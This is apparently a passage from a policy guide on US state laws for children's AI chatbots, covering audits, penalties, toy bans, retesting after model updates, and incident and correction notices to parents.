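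Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from that date. The first child safety audits are due by the same day, so an operator could apparently have an unregistered auditor complete one in December 2028. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the auditing laws because it feared that California's rules would conflict with national and international standards still in development.

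Many families won't get an audit summary before 2032, because operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until then. That would exclude the example tutor and probably many small companion apps. Universities offering a chatbot only for education, and employers offering one only for work, are exempt from the whole chapter on children. An operator that bans children has fewer duties, but it must publish an outline of how it checks ages. Parents could use that outline to judge whether an "adults only" app does more than ask users to tick a box.

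Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If the tutor's 10,000 users all lived in California, a negligent violation affecting all of them could cost its operator up to $50 million. Families can sue over actual harm if the operator broke the rules on crisis response, defaults, notices or harmful behaviour. They can't sue over a missing risk assessment, safety policy or audit summary, so they have the least power to enforce the duties that concern information.

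The June version of the bill would have given parents more. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), it required yearly audits and yearly interface tests, and it would have let people who reported an incident to an operator see other people's reports. The Attorney General would also have published an annual report with recommendations for parents, which might have been the most useful of these documents. A group of trade associations called the bill's duties too prescriptive and burdensome, and another group warned about costs for start-ups. Legislators removed or weakened all four provisions before the final vote.

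### Informing parents or restricting the product

Legislators disagree about how much to expect of parents. The sponsors of the federal CHATBOT Act want to give parents authority over a child's account. ITIF prefers easy-to-use tools that each family can adjust. Supporters of design rules think neither approach is enough because parents are in too weak a position. When Newsom signed California's child safety laws, he said parents "can't compete with the algorithms". New York's law reflects this view, as does Connecticut's, which goes further than most. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut bars operators from offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

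Few parents ever used the V-chip, although it came with every new television, which supports design rules. The main difficulty is defining a harmful design. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, says that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered tutoring and homework tools that don't cause the harms of companion chatbots.

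Children confide in homework chatbots too, so the second objection goes too far if it means that tutors need no such rules. But if the rules are vague, an operator worried about its tutor asking a forbidden question about feelings might make it refuse to discuss feelings, which could discourage a child from seeking help.

California's rule for AI toys is simpler. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) contains a ban until January 1, 2031, on making or selling toys with a companion chatbot for children under 16. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that a temporary ban only postpones the safety problem. It also objected that an earlier draft, which covered toys for anyone under 18, could ban educational tools. The delay could still be worthwhile if researchers use it to test toys with young children,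 though the ban doesn't require such tests.

Regulators also need information to enforce design rules. New York doesn't require operators to test their chatbots for the twelve features or publish results, so its attorney general may depend heavily on complaints. But most children who see a chatbot go wrong don't tell a trusted adult. Published failure rates would help investigators find the products that break the rules.

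Heavy penalties can discourage companies from publishing how often their products fail safety tests. California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful behaviour, so an operator can defend itself with good but imperfect test results. New York bans features that produce certain outputs "at any point" in an interaction, so an operator that reported flattery in 5 of every 100 test conversations would be giving prosecutors evidence, while a rival that never tested would have nothing to report. Lawmakers could remove much of the advantage of not testing by requiring every operator to run the same tests and publish the results.

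### Deciding when to retest

California requires operators to update their child safety policies as needed to keep them accurate. It doesn't specify how to keep a failure rate current, so operators need their own procedure.

Every notice should give the test date and state whether the results apply to the version children now use. The technical document should name the product version, the model and its version, the instructions and filters used with it, and the languages tested. If a developer can change the model without changing its name, the operator should choose a fixed version where one is available.

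| Change | What to retest | When to notify parents |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Everything in the notice | If a result gets worse or a setting changes |
| New instructions or filters | Severe failures, and anything the change could affect | If a result gets worse |
| Memory or voice added | Long conversations, sexual content and emotional dependence | Before the feature becomes available |
| New language or younger users | Everything, in that language or at that age | Before those children start |
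| Changes to parental alerts | Missed, late and false alerts | If alerts become slower or cover less |
| Serious incident | The failure involved, using new conversations based on it | As soon as the operator confirms the incident |
| No known change for six months | A sample of the severe failures | If a result gets worse |

SB 1119 requires a new risk assessment before an operator releases an update that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. An operator can't know whether an update changes performance until it tests it, so it should test every update before deciding whether this rule applies. For an update that substantially modifies a chatbot, the law requires an additional audit before release only if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives operators an incentive to run fewer tests, because they are then less likely to detect an increase.

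Suppose the developer of the tutor's model plans to retire it in March 2027, and the operator tests the replacement (all details are invented). The replacement fails to point the child to help in 30 of 600 conversations that mention self-harm (5%), compared with 18 of 600 (3%) for the old model. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time, so the rise would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

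The operator still can't keep the 3% in its notice, because that figure describes a version children no longer use. It should also run more tests while both versions are available. With 1,800 conversations for each and the same failure rates, chance would produce such a gap only about 2 times in 1,000. If the operator has to switch before it can fix the fault, it could turn off open-ended chat and send parents this message:

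> On March 9, 2027, we changed the AI model in the tutor. In our tests, when a child mentioned self-harm, the new model failed to say where to find help in 5 of every 100 conversations, up from 3 with the old model. We have turned off open-ended chat while we fix this, but your child could still mention self-harm during homework. Please remind your child which adult to turn to.

Parents need a message only about updates that could affect their decisions. Other changes can go in a public list. If the operator also writes to parents each time it corrects a spelling mistake, parents will probably ignore the message about self-harm.

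### Publishing incidents and withdrawing false claims

Under SB 1119, operators must give outsiders a way to report child safety incidents, and California's Attorney General must open a channel for complaints by January 1, 2028. The law doesn't require either to publish the reports. An operator can keep its own public log, with the date, the product version, what the chatbot did, how many children the operator knows were affected, and what it has fixed. It should separate confirmed incidents from unconfirmed reports and leave out anything that could identify a child. The operator should tell the families involved before posting about the incident.

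A product with an obvious "report" button will collect more reports than one whose form is hard to find, even if both fail equally often, so the number of reports doesn't measure the failure rate. The log of reports is more useful for finding failures that the tests missed. If a parent reports that the tutor missed a slang term for self-harm, the operator can add that term to its test conversations.

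A change in the law can make a claim false even when the product stays the same. According to the tutor's page, parents can choose "delete after 30 days" for stored chats. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require operators to keep some records for at least three years. If an operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat, these records include the conversations showing a risk of self-harm. The operator will need to add this exception to the page for families in California before the rule takes effect.

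When an operator discovers a false claim, it should correct every copy, including those in the app-store listing, advertisements and letters to schools. The correction should appear where parents saw the claim and state what was wrong, since a parent who relied on a web page months ago is unlikely to notice a quiet edit. False claims can also lead to lawsuits. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. An operator should keep dated copies of its old notices so that parents, auditors and courts can check what it claimed at the time.
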